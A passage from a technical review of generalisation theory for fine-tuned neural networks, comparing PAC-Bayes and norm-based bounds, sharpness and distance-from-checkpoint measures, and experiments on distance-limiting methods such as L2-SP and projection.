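P may depend on other data from the same task. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) splits a dataset in two, trains the centre of P on one part and computes the guarantee on the other. A developer could do the same by fine-tuning on half of the examples, treating the result as the new reference point and continuing on the other half. This would shorten the distance but also reduce n.

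### Three bounds for fine-tuned networks

Gouk and colleagues did not use PAC-Bayes. They bounded the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of networks can fit random labels. Their set contains every network whose layer j has a norm of at most Bⱼ and lies within Dⱼ of the pre-trained layer. The norm is the largest row sum of absolute weights. With high probability, every network in the set has a generalisation gap of at most

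K × (sum of Dⱼ/Bⱼ) × (product of 2Bⱼ) / √n,

plus a small term that depends only on n and the confidence level. K collects the number of classes, the size of the inputs and the steepness of the loss. Doubling every Dⱼ doubles the main term. Gouk and colleagues note that the product of norms depends mostly on pre-training, while fine-tuning can control the sum of distances. They also derived a version for the Frobenius norm, but it has extra factors that grow with the resolution of the images inside the network. Neither version contains the sharpness of the loss.

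Li and Zhang (2021), in *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks*, returned to PAC-Bayes. In their theorem, Bᵢ limits the most that pre-trained layer i can stretch a vector, and Dᵢ limits the Frobenius distance it travels. The gap is at most

ε + C √((K N² (D₁² + … + D_L²)/ε² + 3 ln(n/δ) + 8) / n).

Here C is the largest possible loss, K depends on the inputs and the size of the network, and δ sets the confidence level. N is a sum with one term for each of the L layers, and each term is the product of Bⱼ + Dⱼ over all the other layers. ε is the change in loss that the noise is allowed to cause. A small ε requires little noise, which makes the distances add more to the bound, as in the earlier trade-off. The theorem uses the layer norms to guarantee that the noise changes the loss by no more than ε, whereas sharpness measures how much the loss actually changes.

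Li and Zhang also measured both distance and flatness. When they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on seven image datasets, each layer moved a short distance relative to its pre-trained size, and the layers near the output moved furthest. On CUB-200-2011, a dataset of bird photographs, networks that started from pre-trained weights tolerated noise in their weights better than networks that started from random ones. With noise of width 0.01, the average training loss was 1.45 for the pre-trained starts and 3.77 for the random starts. With a hundredth of that noise, the losses were 0.61 and 0.81.

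In the bound of Ju, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*, the curvature of the loss weights the distance. Let vᵢ be the change in the weights of layer i, written as a vector, and Hᵢ⁺ the Hessian for that layer with its negative eigenvalues set to zero. Define ℋᵢ as the largest value of vᵢᵀHᵢ⁺vᵢ over all examples. With probability at least 99%,

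expected loss ≤ (1 + ε) × training loss + (1 + ε) √C (√ℋ₁ + … + √ℋ_L) / √n + ξ,

where ε is any fixed small number, C is again the largest possible loss, and ξ shrinks as n^(−3/4).

The square root comes from giving each direction its own amount of noise. In a direction with curvature h and movement v, noise of variance σ² raises the loss in proportion to hσ² and adds a divergence term proportional to v²/(nσ²). The sum is smallest when σ² = v/√(nh), where both terms equal √(v²h/n).

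If the curvature is positive in every direction, vᵀHv is the squared distance multiplied by the directional sharpness along the path that fine-tuning took. Moving a distance of 10 along a direction with curvature 0.01 gives the same value as moving 1 along a direction with curvature 1. The rescaling that changes distance and sharpness separately leaves this product unchanged. In the two-weight network, moving from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1) gives 0.1² × 1 = 0.01. After rescaling, the move from (10, 0.1) to (11, 0.1) gives 1² × 0.01 = 0.01.

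Bounds that combine the ordinary trace with a norm lack this invariance. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that they are still more robust than sharpness alone, because simple rescalings that reduce sharpness often increase the norm. In the two-weight network, however, rescaling the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) increases both sharpness and the norm.

The theorem of Ju and colleagues has several weaknesses:

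- It assumes smooth activation functions. This excludes rectifiers, so it does not strictly cover the ResNets on which they tested it.
- The constant inside ξ contains the cube of a product of all the layers' norms and widths. In a deep network, ξ could be enormous for any realistic n.
- The noise around the checkpoint has the same shape as the noise around the fine-tuned weights, and the formula for that shape contains v. Ju and colleagues describe the shape as fixed, but v depends on the fine-tuning data, so P depends on them too. Allowing for 100 possible widths is cheap, but allowing for every direction in a space with millions of dimensions is not.

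### The test over seven fine-tuning methods

Ju and colleagues tested whether the middle term of their bound tracks the generalisation gap in the loss. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on Indoor (photographs of indoor scenes) and Caltech-256 (photographs of objects), and BERT-Base on MRPC, where the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each point in their plots is one network fine-tuned with one method of limiting overfitting.

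Ju and colleagues count seven methods, including fine-tuning with and without early stopping. Their appendix lists six for ResNet-50: early stopping, weight decay (shrinking the weights slightly at each step), label smoothing (training towards less confident answers), Mixup (training on blends of two images), a penalty on distance travelled and a hard limit on that distance. For BERT-Base it lists all but label smoothing and Mixup. They conclude that the measure "accurately correlates" with the gap in all three cases.

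This is weak evidence because there are so few points. If seven points had a correlation of 0.8, the usual 95% interval for the true correlation would run from 0.12 to 0.97. For four points it would run from −0.70 to almost 1. Two of the methods also restrict distance directly, so the measure may partly reflect which networks were restricted most.

A separate comparison used a vision transformer fine-tuned on clip-art images with noisy labels, under ten distance limits from 0.1 to 1.0. The Hessian measure was of the same order of magnitude as the observed generalisation gap. An earlier distance-based bound had to be divided by 10⁷⁴ to fit on the same plot.

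A practical objection is that Ju and colleagues include the test set when they compute the largest value over all examples, so this version of the measure explains the generalisation gap rather than predicting it.

### How loose the bounds are

Ju and colleagues also computed several bounds for the same fine-tuned networks:

| Bound | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gouk and colleagues | 2.0 × 10⁶⁹ | 2.7 × 10⁶⁹ |
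| Li and Zhang | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁹ |
| Ju and colleagues | 2.26 | 7.23 |

The huge values come from multiplying the layers' norms together. If each of 50 layers contributes a factor of 24, the product is about 10⁶⁹. Values as small as 2.26 can only reflect the leading term of the third bound, without the worst-case constant in ξ.

Even these small values guarantee very little. On CIFAR-100, the bound is 7.23, but a classifier that gives all 100 classes the same probability has a loss of only ln 100 = 4.6. On MRPC, which has two classes, the bound is 3.83, while equal probabilities give a loss of 0.69. On CIFAR-10, the bound is 2.26 before adding the training loss, and equal probabilities give 2.30.

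The simpler bound with equal noise on every weight does no better, because even a little noise raises the loss of real networks too much. Ju and colleagues found that noise of width 0.01 raised the loss of a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 by 0.86. Their Hessian estimate suggests that the width would have to be about 0.003 to keep the rise near 0.1. With CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images, the gap term would then stay below 0.2 only if the whole network moved less than about 0.27. In their own training method, which limits distance, they tried limits of up to 10 for the first layer alone.

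A test set gives a much tighter guarantee than a PAC-Bayes bound. With 400 labelled test examples, a standard inequality shows with 95% confidence that the true error is at most 6 percentage points above the measured error. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) confirms that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are still much weaker than estimates from held-out data.

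### A bound is not a ranking

A loose bound can still rank networks well, since multiplying every bound by 10⁶⁰ leaves their order unchanged. A valid bound can also rank them badly, because a large upper bound doesn't show that the generalisation gap is large. For example, two networks could have bounds of 0.3 and 0.4 but actual gaps of 0.05 and 0.02. Both bounds hold, but they rank the networks in the wrong order.

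Jiang and colleagues found that a looser bound can be better than a tighter one at ranking models by how well they generalise. Their bound for worst-case perturbations is always larger than the corresponding PAC-Bayes bound for random perturbations, yet it correlated better with the generalisation gap. The theory suggests which quantities to try and how to combine them, but experiments are therefore needed to test whether distance and sharpness predict generalisation.

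### Bounds that grow with more data

More training data should reduce overfitting, and a good explanation of generalisation should reflect this. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that several generalisation bounds instead grew with more data. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, one image at a time, until the networks classified 99% of the training images correctly by a fixed margin. With ten times more data, the test error fell by about 63%, but the distance from the starting weights grew about 2.5-fold and the bounds grew almost fivefold.

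With a fixed noise width, the gap term in the PAC-Bayes formula would shrink only slowly in this case. If distance grows as n^0.4, the term shrinks as n^(−0.1), so ten times more data lowers it by only 21%.

Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, the technique of showing that training and test loss are close for a whole set of networks at once. They construct a simple classifier for which it fails. Each input has a few informative numbers and very many noisy ones, and one pass of training adds up the examples, including their noise. On a fresh input, the informative part contributes 4 to the score for the correct class and the noise contributes almost nothing, so the classifier is right. On a training input, the memorised noise adds another 32 to that score.

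Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input changes the score to 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every altered example wrong. The altered dataset is as likely to occur as the original, so a guarantee that covers all such classifiers and nearly all datasets has to allow for this combination of classifier and dataset. It therefore cannot limit the gap to much less than 1, even though the true test error is close to zero. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds have the same limitation here.

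Their result has exceptions. The bounds behaved better when training used larger batches, and the proof does not cover explicit regularisation, such as weight decay or a limit on distance during fine-tuning. The experiments also started from random weights, and fine-tuning from a good checkpoint may leave less to learn.

### Non-vacuous bounds for fine-tuned models

*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) obtained informative, or non-vacuous, bounds for networks with millions of weights and only tens of thousands of training examples by training the noisy network to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound itself. Two later papers avoid bounding changes to all the weights. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) derives non-vacuous bounds for optimised prompts, and *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) derives bounds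 for a small classifier trained on top of the language model Gemma-4-E2B.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study changes inside Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. They fine-tuned it with rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Their prior gives each possible update a probability that halves with every extra bit needed to describe it, so an update of b bits has a KL of about 0.69b. A distance of 2 with s = 0.05 has the same KL as an update of about 1,150 bits.

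Zhu and colleagues found that an ordinary LoRA adapter has so many bits that it gives vacuous bounds. They therefore trained a normal adapter as a teacher, trained a much smaller one to imitate it, and rounded each of the smaller one's numbers to one of five levels. In mathematics, programming and general knowledge, the penalty for the finite number of training questions was 7–8 percentage points. With 440,000 to 505,000 questions, a penalty of that size implies an update of less than a kilobyte. Across these three areas and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above that of the original model and within 6–11% of the small adapter's measured accuracy.

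These guarantees apply to the small adapter, which kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, and only to questions from the same source as the training data. Nagarajan and Kolter had already raised the similar objection that a bound for a simplified network does not fully explain why the original generalises. The method gives the most informative of these results for fine-tuned language models, but its guarantees depend on how briefly one can describe the change to the weights, not on distance or sharpness.

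### When distance costs no data

An analysis of a much simpler model gives another reason to separate the two. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a network that multiplies each input feature by a coefficient, itself the product of two weights, and adds up the results. Only k of the d features matter for the new task. The checkpoint already uses most of these with the correct sign, but m are missing.

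If the data contain no noise and the checkpoint uses no irrelevant features, fine-tuning needs on the order of k + m log d examples. Without a checkpoint, standard methods need about k log d. For k = 100, m = 10 and d = 1,000,000 features, that is roughly 240 examples with the checkpoint and 1,400 without, ignoring constants. With noisy data, fine-tuning has to stop early. Under suitable conditions, it then finds the missing features before it picks up any new irrelevant ones, although irrelevant features already in the checkpoint may remain.

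The saving comes from knowing which features matter and in which direction, rather than from starting close to the right coefficients. Declèves and colleagues show that, when the two weights of each pair start nearly equal in size, training in effect penalises new features but not changes in the size of old ones. Raising an old coefficient from 1 to 100 moves both of its weights from 1 to 10, a distance of 12.7. Adding a new feature with a coefficient of 1 moves two weights from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.4. In this model, the new feature takes more data to learn even though its weights move less.

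## Did the measures work on networks trained from scratch?

Researchers first tested these measures on classifiers trained from random weights. Sharpness predicted how those networks ranked on generalisation better than most norms did, while distance from the starting weights usually predicted the wrong order.

### Large batches and sharp minima

Interest in sharpness grew out of a problem with large batches, the sets of examples used in each training step. Large batches let many processors work in parallel, but they often produced networks that did worse on test data. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, compared batches of 256 examples with batches containing a tenth of the training set. They trained six networks from five random starts each, until the loss stopped improving. To measure sharpness, they let every weight w change by up to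 0.001 × (|w| + 1), searched for the change that raised the training loss most, and expressed the rise as a percentage of one plus the original loss.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (digits) | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
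| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

Training with large batches produced sharper and less accurate networks in all six cases, but a larger rise in sharpness did not always mean a larger loss of accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rose 167-fold and accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. For the shallow network on CIFAR-100, sharpness rose ninefold and accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

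Large batches could also have caused both the sharper minima and the lower accuracy, without sharpness affecting accuracy. When Keskar and colleagues added flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the training images, large-batch training of the deep CIFAR-100 network no longer gave lower accuracy. It reached 65.9%, against 63.1% for small batches with the same additions. The large-batch network's sharpness was still 271, about 20 times that of the original small-batch network.

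*Train longer, generalize better* (2017) offered another explanation for the generalisation gap, that large-batch runs make too few updates, and found that adapting the number of updates could remove the gap completely. One pass through 50,000 images gives 10 updates with batches of 5,000 and about 195 with batches of 256. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that suitable learning rates allow batches of up to 8,192 images on the ImageNet dataset with no loss of accuracy.

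Keskar and colleagues also found that the small-batch networks ended 3 to 10 times farther from their random starting weights than the large-batch ones, yet were more accurate. This was early evidence that a greater distance does not always mean worse generalisation.

### Combining sharpness with a norm

*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues, argued that sharpness is one of two terms in a PAC-Bayes bound and means little without the other, the weight norm. In one experiment, Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images plus a varying number of images with random labels. Every network fitted the correctly labelled images perfectly, but test error rose with the number of random labels. Sharpness alone tracked this rise poorly, but at any given level of sharpness, the networks with higher test error had larger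 norms.

Norms, like sharpness, need a correction for the scale of the network's outputs. After a classifier gets every training example right, larger outputs still lower its loss, so the weights keep growing and the norm depends mostly on when training stopped. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore divided norms by the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.

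On handwritten digits, 32 hidden units were enough to fit the training data, and wider networks had lower test error. The combined measure of sharpness and norm also fell as the width grew to 128 units, but it did not explain the further improvement in test error above that width.

### More than 2,000 networks, one setting at a time

These studies compared few networks and changed one or two things at a time. Jiang and colleagues tested 40 measures on a much larger collection. They chose three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They trained a network for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10 until the training loss reached 0.01, and discarded the few that didn't reach it. Repeats and a second dataset, SVHN (photographed house numbers), brought the total to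 more than 10,000 networks.

The controlled score is a stricter version of Kendall's coefficient that compares only networks that differ in a single setting. Each of the seven settings gives 729 groups of three networks and counts equally in the average.

| Measure | Overall coefficient | Controlled score | Settings ranked in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive worst-case sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 | 7 of 7 |
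| PAC-Bayes measure centred on zero | 0.293 | 0.360 | 5 of 7 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 7 of 7 |
| PAC-Bayes measure centred on the starting weights | 0.064 | 0.066 | 4 of 7 |
| Weight norm | 0.073 | 0.052 | 5 of 7 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | 1 of 7 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | 0 of 7 |

A controlled score of 0.516 means that adaptive sharpness ordered about 76% of pairs correctly. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points to the true generalisation gap and used the result as a measure, which scored 0.487. Weight norm was little better than chance.

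Distance from the starting weights was negatively correlated with the generalisation gap for every setting except depth, so it ranked networks the wrong way. The correlation was most negative for dropout (−0.833) and learning rate (−0.718). Higher values of both usually reduced the gap but left the weights farther from the start. The correlation stayed negative among networks trained without weight decay, which was a possible cause because it pulls weights towards zero and away from their starting values.

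The spectral bound did worst. The spectral norm of a layer is the most that the layer can stretch a vector, and the bound multiplies these norms across layers. The product has more factors in deeper networks, but in this collection deeper networks had smaller generalisation gaps. Correcting for the number of layers changed the coefficient for depth from −0.909 to 0.909. The corrected product still ranked networks the wrong way for the other six settings, even though its overall coefficient was slightly positive, at 0.102.

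Jiang and colleagues also tested how much a measure helps predict which of two networks has the smaller gap when up to two settings are already known. On a scale from 0 to 1, under the choice of settings that gave each measure its lowest score, adaptive sharpness scored 0.054, path norm 0.024 and weight norm 0.004. Much of the information in the measures was therefore already available from the settings. The study covered only fairly small convolutional networks on two image datasets.

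### Failures that an average hides

The controlled score is still an average, so it can hide consistent failures in particular settings. Suppose a measure orders every pair correctly in 95 comparisons of settings and every pair wrongly in another 5. Its average error is 5%, equivalent to a Kendall coefficient of 0.9, but it would always mislead anyone working in one of the five bad cases. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argued that a theory of generalisation should hold across the whole range of settings it is meant to cover, so researchers should judge a measure by its worst case.

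Dziugaite and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training-set size, using ten random seeds for each. They compared pairs of combinations that differed in a single setting, such as a depth of two blocks against three. With ten seeds on each side, every comparison has 100 pairs of networks, and a measure's error is the share of those pairs it orders wrongly. They ignored pairs whose generalisation gaps were too close for the test set to separate. This affected width most, leaving only 328 of 4,000 comparisons.

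Each of the 24 measures got every pair wrong in at least one comparison, whereas a coin flip would get about half of them right.

Which measures failed depended on what changed between networks. Most measures predicted the effect of training-set size well, although some products of layer norms grew with more data in small, shallow networks. When depth changed, many measures failed in most comparisons, though a few PAC-Bayes measures did better. When only the learning rate changed, norm-based measures did best, whereas adaptive sharpness had done best in the earlier experiments by Jiang and colleagues. The two collections of networks differ in several ways, including the use of dropout in most of the earlier ones, so how well a measure ranks depends partly on which networks researchers train.

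Judging a measure by its worst case is a severe standard, because one bad comparison among thousands is enough to fail it. This standard suits a general theory of why networks generalise. A developer who will vary only the learning rate and the number of steps has less reason to care if a measure fails when comparing networks of four and five blocks. That developer needs to know the measure's error over the settings that will vary, which neither study's overall score provides.

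### The mixed record of path norms

In the large study, path norm did better than any other norm in the table, and rescaling the weights between layers does not change it. The earlier evidence was less favourable. Neyshabur and colleagues found that path norm was higher for networks trained on random labels than on true ones, as it should be, but that it could not explain why wider networks generalise better. Dziugaite and Roy found in 2017 that, without regularisation, path norm grew so fast that the error bound based on it became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data, even though they had started from much smaller random weights than usual.

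The result for depth has not held up consistently. In Jiang and colleagues' study, path norm scored 0.934 for depth on CIFAR-10. Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure much better than a coin flip for depth on the same dataset, though path norm had no errors for depth on SVHN.

*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) extended the bound to ResNets and computed it for ImageNet. A zero weight removes every path that runs through it. Versions of ResNet-18 with many weights set to zero had much smaller path norms while still performing well. The paper leaves open whether any training method can combine good accuracy with an informative bound.

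More recently, Zhang and Louis found that a small change in the learning rate, or a switch between variants of gradient descent, can determine whether path norm rises or falls as the training set grows. The PAC-Bayes measure centred on zero was steadier, but it completely failed to capture the differences between learning curves for simpler and more complex data. A bound based on the functions a network is likely to represent, rather than on its trained weights, did capture them.

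### What changes with a pre-trained start

Random starting weights contain no information about the task. This may be why the PAC-Bayes measure scored 0.066 when centred on them and 0.360 when centred on zero. A pre-trained checkpoint already contains useful features, so the poor results for distance from random weights do not show how well distance from a checkpoint predicts generalisation.

Keskar and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to fine-tuning, although both stages used the same data. They saved a network after each of 100 passes of small-batch training and continued training from every saved copy with large batches. Runs from early copies ended up sharp and inaccurate, while runs from later copies ended up flatter and more accurate.

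Fine-tuning is also short, so the weight norm changes little. If the checkpoint has a norm of 100 and every run moves by at most 2, every fine-tuned network has a norm between 98 and 102. A move of 2 at right angles to the checkpoint's weights changes the norm only from 100 to 100.02. The weight norm after fine-tuning therefore depends mostly on the checkpoint, while distance travelled can still differ severalfold between runs from the same checkpoint.

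The third difference is that fine-tuning often stops well above zero training loss. Jiang and colleagues repeated their analysis on networks stopped at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01, which changed the controlled scores considerably:

| Measure | Stopped at 0.01 | Stopped at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive worst-case sharpness | 0.516 | 0.256 |
| PAC-Bayes measure centred on zero | 0.360 | 0.243 |
| Path norm | 0.311 | 0.345 |
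| Weight norm | 0.052 | 0.161 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.341 | −0.269 |
| True gap plus noise | 0.487 | 0.485 |

Adaptive sharpness's score fell by half, to below that of path norm. The noisy copy of the true gap scored almost the same as before, so the gaps had not become harder to rank.

Every network was trained to the same target loss, even when that target was 0.1 instead of 0.01. Fine-tuning runs usually last a fixed number of steps, so they end at different training losses, and Jiang and colleagues warn that the training loss can then predict the generalisation gap by itself. They saw a small sign of this in their own data, where the tiny differences in loss around the 0.01 target had a controlled score of 0.147, almost three times that of the weight norm. Unless researchers compare fine-tuning runs with equal training loss, a measure that seems to predict the results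 may only reflect how closely each run fitted its training data.

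## Does the distance travelled in fine-tuning predict accuracy?

Networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint end up close together in weight space, while networks trained from scratch on the same data usually end up far apart. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on 50,000 images from each of four datasets: photographs, clip art and quick drawings of everyday objects, and chest X-rays. They started some networks from a checkpoint pre-trained on ImageNet and others from random weights. The table gives the distances between the resulting weights.

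| Dataset | Two fine-tuned networks | Two networks trained from scratch | Checkpoint and fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 815 | 165 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 | 157 |
| Drawings | 219 | 777 | 195 |
| X-rays | 200 | 255 | 237 |

The fine-tuned networks were also more accurate on all four datasets. On clip art they reached 74.3%, compared with 57.9% for networks trained from scratch. On the X-rays, where the distances differed less, the advantage was only 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points for each of five diseases.

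The fine-tuned networks also shared a basin, a region of low loss with higher loss around it. To test this, Neyshabur and colleagues measured accuracy along the straight line between two networks' weights, (1 − λ)w₁ + λw₂, with λ from 0 to 1. Accuracy did not dip between two fine-tuned networks, and some points in the middle did slightly better than either end. It did fall between two networks trained from scratch, even when both had started from the same random weights.

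This experiment compares two kinds of starting point, so it cannot show whether distance predicts which fine-tuned networks are more accurate than others. Distance also depends on the task. Of the three sets of everyday objects, the drawings look least like ImageNet. The weights moved furthest on the drawings, and test error was also highest there, at about 33% compared with 21–22% for the other two sets. *TLDChoiceNet* (2026) likewise found that weights move less when the pre-training dataset resembles the new one. Across tasks, a longer distance may therefore just mean that the task is less familiar, so a fair test has to compare runs on the same task.

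### Limiting the distance on purpose

One way to run such a test is to restrict the distance and see whether accuracy improves. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, added a penalty of (α/2)‖w − w⁰‖² to the training loss, a method they call L2-SP (SP stands for "starting point"). With learning rate η and loss gradient g, each step of plain gradient descent becomes

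w ← w − ηg − ηα(w − w⁰).

The last term pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint. If η = 0.01 and α = 0.1, it removes 0.1% of the current displacement at every step. The new output layer has no pre-trained values to return to, so it gets ordinary weight decay instead.

Li and colleagues compared L2-SP with ordinary weight decay on all layers of a ResNet-101. L2-SP raised accuracy from 79.6% to 84.2% on indoor scenes, and from 81.4% to 85.1% on dog breeds. Some of this gain may come from removing weight decay, which pulls the pre-trained weights away from the checkpoint. Scaling each weight's displacement by its Fisher information on the pre-training task made no significant difference to accuracy on the new task.

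Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil, whose bound contains the distance of each layer, used a hard limit instead of a penalty. After each ordinary training step, which takes layer j to some provisional weights Ŵⱼ, their program applies

Wⱼ ← Wⱼ⁰ + min(1, γⱼ / ‖Ŵⱼ − Wⱼ⁰‖) × (Ŵⱼ − Wⱼ⁰),

where γⱼ is the largest distance allowed for that layer. If the limit is 2 and the step ends at a distance of 2.5, the program multiplies the layer's displacement by 0.8. If the step ends inside the limit, nothing changes. This operation is a projection onto a ball around the checkpoint. A second version limits the sum of absolute changes in each row of the weight matrix, to match the norm in their main bound.

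Gouk and colleagues and Li and Zhang each tested these methods on seven image datasets, again with a ResNet-101. The average accuracies were:

| Method | Gouk and colleagues | Li and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without a limit | 71.4% | 81.9% |
| Label smoothing | 78.1% | 83.1% |
| L2-SP | 77.1% | 84.1% |
| Projection, Frobenius distance | 79.8% | 83.6% |
| Projection, row sums | 80.9% | not in the main comparison |

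Restricting the distance improved accuracy on average in both studies, but projection gained 8.4 points for Gouk and colleagues and 1.7 for Li and Zhang. The datasets only partly overlap, and the baselines were very different. On photographs of aircraft, projection raised accuracy over unrestricted fine-tuning from 51.8% to 69.6% for Gouk and colleagues, and from 74.0% to 74.9% for Li and Zhang. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from compensating for poorly tuned training. The studies' results also conflict on whether projection beats the penalty.

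Label smoothing does not restrict the weights, yet its average was within about a point of L2-SP in both studies. Fine-tuning on small datasets seems to benefit from several kinds of regularisation, so the gains from limiting distance do not show that the shorter distance caused them.

Li and Zhang found that using the same distance limit for every layer restrains only the layers near the output, which move furthest. They therefore set the tightest limit on the layer nearest the input and increased it by a constant factor with each later layer. Their full method averaged 84.9%, but it also corrects suspicious labels and gives less weight to examples with a high loss, so the layerwise limits may account for only part of the improvement.

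### Dataset size and label noise

If limits on distance work by preventing overfitting, they should help most when data are scarce. The cleanest evidence comes from Caltech-256, because Li and colleagues changed only the number of training images. L2-SP raised accuracy by 2.0 points with 30 images per class and by 1.1 points with 60.

Differences between datasets can outweigh this effect. In Li and Zhang's experiments, projection gained 0.3 points on flowers, with 10 training images per class, but 3.6 points on dog breeds, with 90 per class. On car models, with 37 images per class, it lost 0.4 points. Similarity to the pre-training data is a likely reason. The dog photographs come from ImageNet, so a network that stays near an ImageNet checkpoint may keep what it learned from some of the test images.

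Label noise gives a more direct test, since a network can fit randomly wrong labels only by memorising them. Li and Zhang changed some of the training labels for indoor scenes and fine-tuned a ResNet-18:

| Wrong training labels | Without a limit | With projection | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 65.0% | 69.5% | 4.4 |
| 40%, random | 57.5% | 62.7% | 5.2 |
| 60%, random | 44.6% | 51.2% | 6.6 |
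| 80%, random | 27.1% | 30.2% | 3.1 |
| 25%, from another network | 67.5% | 68.9% | 1.4 |

The gain grew with label noise up to 60% and shrank at 80%, where few correct labels were left. It was smallest when the wrong labels were another network's predictions. Such mistakes follow patterns in the images, so the network can probably fit many of them without memorising each image, and a distance limit does less to prevent this.

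### The best distance is not zero

With an untrained output layer, accuracy at a distance of zero is close to chance, so it must rise with distance at first, even if it falls later. Gouk and colleagues saw this rise and fall on photographs of pets when they multiplied all the tuned limits on distance by the same factor. Very tight limits caused underfitting, and very loose ones caused overfitting. Accuracy fell only slightly under loose limits, which they attribute to early stopping, because a run that ends early may never reach a loose limit.

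The correlation between distance and accuracy depends on which runs a study includes. If accuracy peaks at a distance of 3 and falls off equally on both sides, runs at distances 1, 2 and 3 give a rank correlation of 1, and runs at 3, 4 and 5 give −1. All five together give 0, even though distance determines accuracy exactly. A study with low learning rates and short runs could therefore show accuracy rising with distance, while one with high learning rates and long runs could show it falling.

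### Tests without a distance limit

An experiment that limits the distance travelled shows what happens when a developer restrains training. Whether distance predicts which of several unrestrained runs is best is a separate question, with less evidence and weaker support for distance.

Bassi, Ataman and Cho (2024), in *Generalization Measures for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer*, fine-tuned mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, on English sentence pairs from the XNLI dataset. The task is to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They then tested the networks in 14 other languages without further training, which is the meaning of "zero-shot" here. They used four training methods with eight random seeds each:

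- ordinary training with the AdamW optimiser
- sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the loss at a nearby worst-case perturbation of the weights
- a penalty on the Fisher trace
- multi-view subword regularisation (MVR), which makes predictions agree across different ways of splitting words into pieces.

Distance from the checkpoint showed no strong relation to accuracy. The networks with the Fisher penalty had travelled far and were less accurate than the others, but among the other networks, greater distance did not go with lower accuracy. Bassi and colleagues show the result only as a scatter plot, without a correlation coefficient, so a weak relation remains possible.

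They report a clearer result for sharpness, which they measured as the rise in loss after a small step uphill. Its correlation with accuracy on XNLI was −0.85 for ordinary training, −0.79 for MVR, −0.67 for the Fisher penalty and −0.58 for SAM. For mT5-small, another multilingual model, it was −0.41. On PAWS-X, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, the correlations for three models ranged from −0.29 to −0.71. PAWS-X covers only seven languages, so even the correlation of −0.71 has a 95% interval that includes zero.

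These coefficients compare languages rather than networks. For each training method, Bassi and colleagues measured sharpness on each language's data and tested whether accuracy was lower in languages where the loss was steeper. Distance travelled can't be tested this way, because a network has the same weights for every language. The sharpness result also depends on how sharpness is defined. When Bassi and colleagues searched for the largest perturbation that keeps the loss low, as Jiang and colleagues had done, the coefficients for the four mBERT methods ranged from −0.47 to 0.25.

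*Causal Data Augmentation for Robust Fine-Tuning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) fine-tuned a network, pre-trained to make predictions from tables, on synthetic data from several generators. Three generators led to similar median distances, around 0.01, but substantially different accuracy. A fourth had a similar median, but some of its runs travelled as far as 0.35, and the networks fine-tuned on its data generalised poorly. With two others the weights hardly moved, which the paper takes as a sign that the training signal was too weak or misaligned. It concludes that distance alone is "an unreliable indicator of fine-tuning success". An extreme distance may still be a useful warning that a run has gone wrong, but ordinary distances did not show which generators were better.

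### Accuracy on shifted data

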